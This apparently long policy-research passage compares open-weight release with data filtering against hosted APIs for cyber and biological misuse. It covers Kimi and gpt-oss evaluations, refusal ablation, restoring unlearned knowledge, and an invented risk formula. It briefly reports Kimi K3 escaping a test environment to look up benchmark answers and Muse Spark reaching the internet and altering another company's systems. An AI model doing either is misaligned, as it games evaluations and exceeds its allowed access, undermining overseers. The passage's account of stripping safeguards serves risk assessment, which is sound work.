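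An attacker could also make up for the lost skill by running the model more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts and the other version on about 54%. With five attempts, the released model would exceed the 90.5% that the other version scored with three. This is a rough estimate, because real tasks vary in difficulty and a model may never solve some of them. But a person with the weights can make as many attempts as they can pay for, whereas a provider can notice a customer who keeps attacking the same program.

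### What Moonshot's own test can show

Although the test is unpublished, Moonshot's comparison of two versions of one model is good evidence that removing the security data didn't reduce the skill to a low level. Both versions got the same tasks, hints and number of attempts, so any bias in the test should affect them about equally. Moonshot also had little reason to invent such a modest effect.

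It is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the model is in absolute terms. Antipov points out that a score of 81% doesn't mean the model can break into eight programs out of ten, because it was given a hint and the faulty code. A real attacker may have to find the fault first and avoid being noticed, but can also run the model for longer and combine it with other tools.

An in-house test is also a poor basis for ranking models from different companies. Moonshot aims to keep its open weights behind the most capable closed models in hacking, and K3.1 Pro also ranks behind DeepSeek's open model on Moonshot's own test. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, found the reverse. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the company's Cyber Index and DeepSeek's model scored 57%. The two tests measure different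 things, so both results may be accurate, but Moonshot's ranking depends on its choice of test.

Artificial Analysis ran its tests at launch, before the weights were public. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but no outside test of the model's hacking skill seems to have appeared by early December. Such a test would show whether the published model matches the one Moonshot demonstrated. Fine-tuning the weights on security tasks and measuring how quickly the score rises would be even more useful. Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore what Moonshot tried to weaken. An attacker may not bother to restore it, since the version without the removal was only slightly better.

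### How closely hacking follows programming

Moonshot's explanation that hacking skill grows out of general programming skill seems incomplete, because a model can lead at programming without leading at hacking. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 entered one public ranking of programming ability in first place, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, two government bodies found it far behind the leading American models at hacking.

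The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on recent faults in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average for the leading American models as 76.2%. Those models ran code of their own choosing in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 never did.

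K3 had done that in a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test. The most likely reason is that Moonshot's tasks are easier, with hints and a wider range of software. K3.1 Pro's 81% is therefore not evidence that it would match the American models on ExploitBench.

UK AISI and CAISI also let K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attack, so a well-run company would be harder to break into.

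The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. A model trained on a guarded model's answers might learn ordinary programming but get few examples of exploits, because the guarded model refuses to write them. If so, K3's training data was filtered by accident, and the protection was rather fragile, given how quickly the next version of Kimi improved.

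The security company Irregular, which ran K3 on its own machines, concluded instead that K3's remaining gap to the best closed models lay less in basic security knowledge than in working reliably through long tasks and recovering from setbacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes strong results on short technical problems and, for the first time with an open-weight model, a verified success in one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. K3 had no verified success in open-ended research on real targets.

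The pattern of improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro fits this account well. These are Artificial Analysis's scores as Franzen reports them:

| Test | What it covers | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks carried out at a computer's command line | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Computer security tasks | 58% | 95% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work in business software | 58% | 73% |
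| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23% | 25% |

The model improved greatly on tasks where it has to act, check the result and try again. It improved only a little at answering hard academic questions and at scientific programming. Hacking skill therefore seems to track the ability to carry out long tasks with tools more closely than it tracks knowledge or general programming skill. This is a problem for a developer who wants to remove hacking skill, because the ability to carry out long tasks is also what customers most want from an agent.

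### Testing the contrast with biology

These results suggest that there are two kinds of hazard. Knowledge-based hazards, such as biological weapons, depend on specific findings that are hard to discover by trial and error, while skill-based hazards, such as hacking, depend on a general ability to plan, test and correct. On this view, filtering should work well for biology and badly for hacking, as it did in *Deep Ignorance* and at Moonshot.

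But the two experiments differed in much more than their subject. O'Brien and colleagues kept the documents out from the start of training and tested small models, mostly on whether they recognised facts. Moonshot removed data late in training and tested a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on long practical tasks. A thorough filter might have looked very effective in Moonshot's experiment if the test had been multiple-choice questions about the history of computer viruses. If O'Brien and colleagues had asked a strong agent with a search tool to plan a laboratory project, their filter might have looked weak.

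The modular models of Roland and colleagues allow a more even comparison, because one method removed both virology and cybersecurity knowledge from them about as well as filtering did. Those models were too small to carry out a long attack, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing the knowledge would also remove the practical skill.

OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss also covered both biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst-case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs* describes how the company trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a system to find a hidden string. Both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" level in both fields. The full paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*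 (2025), reports that the retrained model was at best marginally ahead of existing open models on biology tests.

A browser and hostile training did not make gpt-oss dangerous in biology, and capture-the-flag training did not make it an outstanding hacker. The simplest explanation is that the model's general ability limited it in both fields. This supports O'Brien's worry about later models, since an agent that is better at using what it finds would get more from the same browser.

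Both fields also require facts and skill. The Firefox attacks depended on a specific fact, the location of a fault, which GLM-5.3 got from a public document. A biological project needs someone who can plan experiments and work out why one has failed, and many of its methods are also used in ordinary research. A filter that left those methods in place would not remove all of the hazard.

The contrast is still useful, mainly because hackers can test ideas faster than biologists can. A hacker's agent can make thousands of attempts in a day, while a biologist may wait weeks for one result. Removing knowledge should therefore delay a biological project more than a hacking project of similar difficulty. This difference will shrink if laboratories become more automated or computer predictions of biological experiments become more reliable.

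### Allowing a skill to some people

A provider can't remove hacking skill from a hosted model without making the model worse at other work, but it can limit who uses the skill. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits on its own, only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 faults in important software. An open-weight developer can't limit who uses its model. As Moonshot argues, open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review, but they also let attackers check the same systems.

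Hosting helps only if the provider uses its controls. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Someone who wanted help with hacking would have gained little from downloading K3 instead of using a hosted copy with the same weak safeguards.

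### Harms missing from the list

A developer who filters training data has to decide beforehand which harms matter. A list of weapons-related subjects would miss the fraud, propaganda and flattery in the earlier cases. Agents also behave in ways developers don't expect. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

A hosted model may be no safer when such a fault first appears, because its classifiers have no rule for it either. But a provider that notices the fault can add a rule or restrict the model's access to outside tools.

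A more drastic form of filtering would include only the training data a model needs for its job. Sarah Edwards, a British member of parliament, asked at a hearing in October 2026 why developers have to train models on everything, when a public service might need one only for very specific tasks. A model trained mainly on tax forms would probably be useless to hackers and bioweapons researchers, even for misuses its developer had not foreseen. But it would also lack most of the abilities that people download large general models for, and its developer might struggle to make it good even at tax forms, because models learn much of their language and reasoning from unrelated text.

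## Estimating both risks on one scale

A monitored API fails when somebody gets past its controls, and a filtered open-weight model fails when somebody restores the knowledge that was removed. A short formula can express both risks in the same unit, which makes it easier to see what a developer needs to know before choosing between them.

### A formula for each arrangement

Divide the people who might misuse the model into classes with roughly equal abilities, such as novices and skilled teams. For each class, the formula needs six numbers:

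- n is the number of people or teams who would try to misuse the model.
- b is the chance that one of them gets past the API's controls.
- U is the uplift they then get from the complete model, weighted by the harm they could do with it.
- r is the weighted uplift that the open-weight model still gives after knowledge removal.
- q is the chance that one of them gets hold of a copy with the knowledge restored.
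- V is the weighted uplift from that restored copy.

The risk from each class is then:

API risk = n × b × U

Open risk = n × [(1 − q) × r + q × V]

The second formula has two parts because an attacker who never gets a restored copy can still use the filtered one. Adding up the classes gives the total for each arrangement.

For a single class, n is the same on both sides and drops out. The open release is no riskier than the API if (1 − q) × r + q × V is at most b × U. As long as a restored copy is more useful than a filtered one, this is the same as:

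q ≤ (b × U − r) / (V − r)

If r is greater than b × U, the filtered model already gives the average attacker more help than the API lets through, so no amount of tamper resistance can make the open release as safe as the API. If removal works perfectly (r = 0) and a restored copy is as useful as the complete model (V = U), the condition becomes q ≤ b, which means restoring the knowledge has to be at least as hard as getting past the API's controls.

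The answer therefore depends on which API the developer compares the filtered model with. The same model might be safer than the two hosted models that FAR.AI jailbroke cheaply but more dangerous than the two that withstood its attacks.

The formula also assumes that the same number of people try in both cases. More may try with an open-weight model, since someone who would never send a suspicious prompt to a company's servers might run one at home.

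### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 skilled teams want to misuse a model. All numbers below are invented, and the unit of risk is the uplift that one novice gets from the complete model.

| Class | n | b | U | r | q | V | API risk | Open risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 50 | 27.8 |
| Skilled teams | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 | 10 | 33 |
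| Total | | | | | | | 60 | 60.8 |

The totals are almost equal, but the risk comes mostly from different people. Novices account for 50 of the API's 60 points, because there are so many of them and one in twenty gets past its safeguards. With open weights, more than half of the risk comes from the ten teams, because most of them can restore the knowledge the developer removed. Compared with the API, the open release nearly halves the risk from novices and more than triples the risk from teams.

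Suppose one team uploads its restored copy and half of the novices get it. The novices' q rises from 0.01 to 0.5 and the open total rises to 443, and the developer can do nothing about it.

A provider can lower the API's total after release. If it patches the jailbreak that most novices were using, and their b falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the total falls to 20. The open-weight model couldn't match that even if nobody restored the knowledge, because the uplift left after removal would still add up to 25.

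The expected open risk depends heavily on how likely a team is to publish the restored model, which no test of the model can measure. Suppose each team that restores the knowledge has a 5% chance of publishing the result. If the teams act independently, the chance that at least one of the ten publishes is 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.05)^10, or about 34%. The expected open risk is then about 189, more than three times the API's. Even with a 1% chance per team, it is about 90.

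The ranking also depends on the number of teams. With five teams instead of ten, and no upload, the API's total is 55 and the open release's is 44.3, so the open release is safer. With 20 teams, the API is safer, with a total of 70 compared with 93.8 for the open release.

Better defences elsewhere in society would lower both totals. If DNA companies screened every order, for instance, a biological project would be harder whichever model someone used, so U, r and V would all fall. If they fell in proportion, both arrangements would be safer but their ranking would stay the same. Tse and colleagues weigh such defences against where people run a model, who might misuse it and what it can do. They recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor.

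### The numbers of attackers and break-ins

Nobody has a good count of the people who would try to misuse a model, since providers can count only those they catch. Zhang suggests borrowing from computer security, where analysts study attackers' strategies, aims and constraints. This could help a developer decide which classes of attacker to include, but it would not show how many people are in each.

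Red-teaming of hosted models comes closest to measuring b. But testers usually report successes per attempt or the hours they needed for one success, whereas the formula requires the chance that a particular person succeeds before giving up or losing their account.

The same results also affect the estimate of U, because a jailbreak can make a model less capable, as happened to Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's tests. U should be the uplift from the jailbroken model, which may be well below the uplift its developer could get from it.

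### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

The most detailed evidence about V comes from OpenAI, which attacked gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. The company assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. It then took that attacker's role, using its own reinforcement learning system.

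OpenAI began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, the company also trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and in-house collections. The model was worst at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI used o3 to insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

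For one new test, biologists with doctorates wrote down more than 100 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. OpenAI kept 52 of them, each with three questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, and asked 12 experts to answer one question per protocol for comparison. Troubleshooting an experiment is much closer to practical help than answering the multiple-choice questions in most filtering studies.

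After training, gpt-oss scored above the expert baseline on long written questions about creating biological threats. The released version had scored zero because it refused to answer. The trained version scored below experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how, but lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, its average score was about the same as o3's.

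The hacking version gained much less. OpenAI trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss got through any of the simulated computer networks without hints. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for faults could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

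These results compare V with U and leave out b. In biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 trained not to refuse as a stand-in for the most that anyone could get by jailbreaking the hosted model, which is the same as setting b to 1. In the invented example, a novice gets 0.8 from a restored copy and 1 from the complete model, so the open-weight model looks slightly safer if b is left out. Because the API lets through only one novice in twenty, the average novice gets 0.05 from it, and a novice with a restored copy gets 16 times as much.

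For hacking, OpenAI used the ordinary version of o3, because it refused only 0.7% of the tasks. This better represents what customers could get, although the tasks were exercises, which a provider has little reason to block. The tests also did not include account bans or any other response to a customer who attacked real targets.

OpenAI tried to limit the hazardous knowledge in gpt-oss by filtering its training data. It reused an earlier model's filter for weapons-related text and kept only about half of several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, the company compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, they scored about the same in biology.

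Cutting the biology data had no visible effect on r for this model. The comparison is rough, since the two models differed in other ways, and halving a dataset is far milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI suggested that if the extra biology text had made so little difference, an attacker might gain little by putting it back. But the company didn't test this, and it lists restoring the filtered documents among the steps that might have made its attack stronger. Its experiment therefore provides little evidence about q, the chance of restoring knowledge that a developer has successfully removed.

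### Stripping refusals from Llama and Inkling

Other tests measure how much more dangerous a model becomes when it stops refusing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the share of dangerous questions a model agrees to answer by its accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge. The paper calls the product "effective dangerous capabilities" and defines the safety gap as the change in this product when an attacker removes the safeguards.

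They removed refusals in two ways. The first was fine-tuning the model on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The second was refusal ablation, which needs no fine-tuning. It compares the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusing, then edits the weights so that they no longer add to the activations along that direction.

In the Llama-3 family, most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, and the stripped versions with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, staying at about 55% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and about 85% for the largest (405 billion). For the largest model, the product of compliance and accuracy could rise from under 0.05 to as much as 0.81. The gap between the original and stripped versions grew with model size mainly because larger models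 knew more.

Multiplying the scores is a reasonable shortcut, since a public test can't include real instructions for making weapons. But the WMDP questions are harmless, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do worse on dangerous ones. Guessing gets 25% of the questions right, so a model with no hazardous knowledge that answered 95% of requests would still score 0.24. Anyone using this measure on a filtered model would have to correct for guessing, or even perfect removal would seem to leave a large gap.

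Fine-tuning lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but refusal ablation had little effect on it. An attacker with the weights can therefore use ablation to avoid much of the damage that jailbreaks sometimes do to a hosted model's answers.

The Llama-3 models relied mainly on refusal training, so these experiments don't provide a value for r or for the chance of restoring missing knowledge.

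In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American AI developer Thinking Machines describes how it tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its own staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it, and tried harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations then looked for different problems. FAR.AI covered weapons and hacking, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users.

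Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. The altered versions performed comparably to existing open-weight models on weapons and hacking tasks, and the company concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk. It published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the comparison was. The attack was also milder than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines describes training its models only to comply, not to get better at dangerous tasks.

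In the formula's terms, Thinking Machines compared the V of its own models with the V of other people's models. This helps show what the release adds to existing risk, but not whether an API would have been safer. The company is interested in removing biological knowledge during training, but it calls this an open research question and did not base its case for releasing Inkling on it.

### The comparison nobody has published

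These studies, together with two from earlier in the debate, each measure part of the problem:

| Study | Open-weight model tested | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Small models with biology knowledge filtered out | The same models without filtering, and with no controls around them |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, trained to be as dangerous as possible | o3 without refusals in biology, ordinary o3 in hacking, other open models |
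| Dombrowski and colleagues | Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 with refusals removed | The same models with refusals |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling, trained to comply | Existing open-weight models |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 with its own safeguards | Claude models with their safeguards |

None of these studies compares an open-weight model that lacks hazardous knowledge with a complete model behind working API controls. The studies of filtered models did not include an API, and Fasano and colleagues tested API safeguards using an open-weight model whose developer had not removed its hacking knowledge.

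Even the simpler measurements are rare. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026) that existing tests mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They propose more suitable approaches and review 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

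*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes tests with malicious fine-tuning as uncommon. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

An open-weight model may give less uplift than another company's hosted model just because it is older or weaker, so a fair test of knowledge removal would compare two versions of the same model. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models in 2026 have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average. UK AISI found a similar lag in hacking, where GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

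A developer could train two versions of a model, one on filtered data and one on all the data. One group of testers would use the full version through an API with the developer's usual classifiers, logs and account bans. A second group would get the weights of the filtered version. A third would have only a search engine, to show what people can do without either model. All the groups would work on the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous project, with equal time and money, and graders would not know which group produced each answer.

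Such a trial would have to be large. If 5% of novices succeeded through the API and 2% with the filtered weights, the developer would need nearly 600 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Each group would be more than three times the number of people who actively took part in Anthropic's first large bug-bounty test. Skilled teams are even harder to recruit in large numbers, and they account for more than half of the open risk in the invented example.

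The filtered group would also need a browser and other tools. Casper and colleagues point out that experts are better than other people at finding answers to technical questions online, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model might make poor use of a search engine because it wouldn't know what to look for. They knew of no direct test of this with large models on complex, realistic tasks, so there is no good estimate of r for an agent yet.

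A developer could get a first estimate of q by letting customers fine-tune the filtered model on its servers before releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer would usually not restrict the training data at this stage, so malicious customers would have little reason to disguise theirs. The developer could then see who tried to restore the removed knowledge and how far they got. But anyone who succeeded could use the restored model until the developer noticed, and careful attackers might wait for the weights to be released.

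### Why tests give only a lower bound

Suppose testers try 20 ways of restoring the hazardous knowledge removed from a model, and the best one raises its score on a test of that knowledge to 40%. That score is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because an untried method might reach 60%. Tests of a hosted model also give only a lower bound, because an untried jailbreak may work better than all the known ones.

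Evaluators cannot test every possible prompt. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. They therefore asked whether attacks on a model's weights and activations could give a more cautious estimate of risk than attacks through its prompts.

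Researchers attacked 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained to unlearn hazardous biology, with five prompt methods and six kinds of tampering. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks restored at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. UK AISI staff then used their own prompt attacks, which the researchers working on the defences had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat these attacks on 60 of the 65 versions.

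Fine-tuning a model can therefore give its developer a fairly cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might bring out, even if it plans to keep the model behind an API. The estimate could still be too low, because the secret attacks did better than fine-tuning on five versions, and all the versions came from one small model.

Tse and colleagues say simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on a model's worst behaviour. This claim is roughly right for prompt attacks, which seldom beat fine-tuning in Che and colleagues' experiment. But it is wrong for tampering, because an attacker may have better data or a better method than the testers, as retests of the unlearning method TAR showed.

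Testers have concentrated on fine-tuning, but an attacker can also reduce the precision of the weights, delete some of them, merge the model with another one or train a new model on its answers. Casper and colleagues report that nobody has yet studied most of these methods as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models.

Error bars don't cover this kind of uncertainty. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses an open-weight programming model, explains that its intervals combine error from the limited number of questions with error from variation in the model's answers. A narrow interval means that the testers measured their chosen method precisely, but a different method might not give a similar score.

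A comparison based on two lower bounds can therefore rank the two options wrongly. In the invented example, suppose testers have missed some attacks, and the true q for novices is 0.05 instead of 0.01. The open release's total then rises from 60.8 to 92, and the API looks much safer. If testers have also missed some jailbreaks, and the true b for novices is 0.1, the API's total is 110 and the open release is safer.

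A developer can avoid estimating q by assuming that every attacker gets a restored copy. In the example, the open total would then be 840, or 14 times the API's. A developer that could accept this risk would not need knowledge removal. OpenAI and Thinking Machines made roughly this argument for gpt-oss and Inkling, judging that altered versions were not dangerous enough to prevent release. If the risk were too high under this assumption, the developer would need an estimate of q, and neither company has published one.

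## Whether the two risks can be compared at all

Nobody has published a good estimate of how likely attackers are to restore removed knowledge, but a missing estimate doesn't make two risks incomparable. Most people know that a motorway is more dangerous to cross than a quiet lane without having looked up the figures. People who call the risks of open weights and monitored APIs "incommensurable" may have any of four claims in mind:

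- Hosted controls and missing knowledge do different jobs.
- The estimates of the two risks are too uncertain to rank.
- The values at stake, such as preventing deaths and spreading power widely, share no scale.
- Some hazards should rule out open release whatever the estimate.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the other three.

### Four meanings of "incommensurable"

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two values incommensurable when no single unit measures both. Two options are incomparable only when no positive relation, such as being better, worse or equally good, holds between them. Options can therefore be comparable without a common unit. For example, a patient may be sure that losing a leg would be worse than losing a job without being able to say how many times worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*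 instead calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Chang's usage is more convenient here because it separates measuring from ranking.

A comparison also needs a criterion. Two careers may be easy to rank by financial security but hard to rank by sense of purpose. If a developer compares two ways of releasing a model by the number of people likely to die from biological misuse, the same unit applies to both, because a death counts the same whether the killer used a downloaded copy or an API.

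This largely answers the claim that the two safeguards can't be compared because they do different jobs. A smoke alarm wakes people and a fire door slows the flames, yet an insurer can still compare how many deaths each prevents. The difference still matters because of what Chang calls nonsubstitutability, which means that even the better option may not replace what is lost by giving up the other. A developer who removes virology from a model and publishes the weights loses the means to spot a fraud ring, and removing virology doesn't make up for that loss, even if the release lowers the total risk.

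The claim about uncertainty is closest to the incomparability thesis, which holds that nobody can assess the trade-off for the most dangerous capabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which some options appear incommensurable only because people know too little about them. That view fits this case well, because there is presumably a fact about which arrangement would lead to more deaths, even if nobody can discover it before the release. In Chang's terms, the incomparability thesis is therefore misnamed, because it concerns what people can know, and better experiments could prove it wrong.

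The lack of a common scale for values matters more when a developer asks which arrangement is better overall. Suppose a health ministry can't decide whether to host a medical model or publish it. Hosting would prevent some misuse, while publishing would let clinics keep patient records to themselves and avoid depending on one company. If the two plans were equal, a 1% cut in the cost of hosting would make hosting better. If the ministry still can't decide after the cut, the plans were probably not equal to begin with.

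Philosophers call this the Small Improvement Argument, and they disagree about what it shows. The plans may be incomparable, or the word "better" may be too vague to settle the matter. Chang thinks such options can be "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable besides better, worse and equal. Casper and colleagues describe the conflict of values behind such cases: publishing some models might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might concentrate a great deal of power. One can still ask which plan would lead to fewer deaths.

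Anyone who claims that some hazards rule out open release is ranking those hazards above its benefits, and so can't also call the two incomparable. Chang describes values that "trump" others, as the use of one's limbs might outrank any amount of chocolate. In a milder version, only a large enough amount of the more important value outranks any amount of the other. A strict rule that any chance of a man-made epidemic outranks every benefit would forbid the API as well, since somebody might jailbreak it. A rule that forbids only open release needs a threshold, so the developer still has to estimate whether the release would cross it, even though the rule was meant to avoid that estimate.

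### An argument against parity

The case for treating open release as a separate kind of risk doesn't depend on the word "incommensurable". It can start from three premises:

1. A provider can correct an API's risk after release, but a developer can't correct the risk of published weights.
2. Tests before release set no upper limit on what later actors will do with the weights.
3. For harms that could kill very large numbers of people, an error with no upper limit is unacceptable.

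The conclusion is that no degree of knowledge removal can make an open-weight model as safe as a monitored API.

Casper and colleagues support the first two premises, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, come close to supporting the third, but neither group draws the conclusion. Casper and colleagues expect a good future to include both open and closed models, and say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said it is hard to overstate how much open models help safety research and spread power. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish a model when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks.

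### Can only the API be corrected?

Özcan and colleagues say that open-weight models have "no undo button", and nobody seriously disputes this. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions on open models, accepts that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories to the letter, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed later.

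They object to the other half of the premise, pointing out that closed models can also be breached, be misused or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If thieves publish a hosted model's weights, its provider can't undo that either.

The comparison depends heavily on the chance of theft. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody steals and publishes the hosted model's weights during its useful life. The expected harm from theft is then about a tenth of the harm from publishing the complete model on purpose. A filtered release would do less harm than that if the removal lasted well enough to prevent more than 90% of the harm. With a 1% chance of theft, removal would have to prevent more than 99%. The filtered model doesn't have to do quite this well, because misuse through the API adds to the hosted model's total harm.

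The letter also calls a small number of closed models "single points of failure". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* had made a similar point in 2024, using the example of Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks on computer chips. The attacks created enormous security risks because so much of the world relied on the same few processor designs. One jailbreak for a popular hosted model could likewise let everyone who wants to misuse it do so on the same day.

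A provider can also repair a central safeguard for everyone on the same day, which isn't possible with copies that others have already downloaded. Open-weight models share faults too, since thousands of modified versions may be built from one set of weights, and a flaw in the original will reach most of them.

Closed models have also done damage without being stolen or misused by customers. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a security test in which the testing company's configuration mistake let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, nearly four weeks after it had opened the model's API to the public. Meta could still restrict or withdraw the hosted model, but it was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, after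 which it could not restrict or withdraw that version.

Others can act against a dangerous open-weight model even though its developer can't. MacCarthy argues that a legal ban could apply to the platforms that distribute the weights and the cloud companies that run them. This would push the model onto the dark web, where ordinary companies would not look for it. Determined misusers might look there, but they would still need a way to run it.

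The cost of running the largest models is a real obstacle. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026) estimates that a model with 8 trillion parameters would need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 processors, at roughly $10,000 a day. If cost grows in proportion to size, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would cost about $3,500 a day. That is too much for most individuals but well within a criminal gang's budget, and the price will fall as chips improve. The first premise is therefore right about the developer but somewhat understates what governments and cloud companies can do.

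### What later actors might do

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only make this harder. They also report that other defences failed when retested, as TAR did. Papers often describe defences that survived thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best ones added after initial training lasted only several hundred steps when a second team attacked them.

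Filtering does better than those methods, but some research suggests that language models can piece together a general fact from many training documents, none of which states it. Casper and colleagues therefore ask whether a dangerous ability could emerge from data that a filter has approved. A test at release might miss such an ability if it appears only when someone gives the model better tools or more time to reason.

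One objection is that tests of a hosted model also give only a lower bound. Another is that a release can't add more risk than the difference between the new model and whatever misusers already have. If the best existing open model already gives an attacker 70% of the help that the restored new model would give, the release adds at most the other 30%. A developer who measures risk this way doesn't need to foresee every attack, provided that new attacks work about equally well on both models.

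*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* builds its method around this "marginal risk". An assessor first describes the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then looks for evidence of the risk that open models add. The assessor next considers how easily society could defend against that added risk, and finally states their assumptions. The paper applied this standard to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete.

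The baseline can be a closed model behind an API, in which case the assessor has to examine how well the API's safeguards work and can't assume that a closed release is safer. According to the incomparability thesis, nobody can make this comparison. The paper tried the method on two harms, but didn't compare them in detail with a specific API. It judged the added risk low for automated searches for software faults and considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented to them.

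The judgement about software faults now looks dated, since open-weight models can now turn published fixes into working attacks. The paper acknowledges that its method doesn't account for "unknown unknowns" and can't weigh the benefits of openness against the risks. The second premise concerns unknown attacks, so the marginal-risk method only reduces the problem.

Another weakness of using other open models as the baseline is that every release raises it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, criticises OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss on these grounds, calling the standard "a moving target". If each new model gives attackers only 5% more help than the last, every developer can truthfully say its release adds little, but after 20 releases attackers have more than two and a half times as much help as at the start.

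### Errors that nobody can afford

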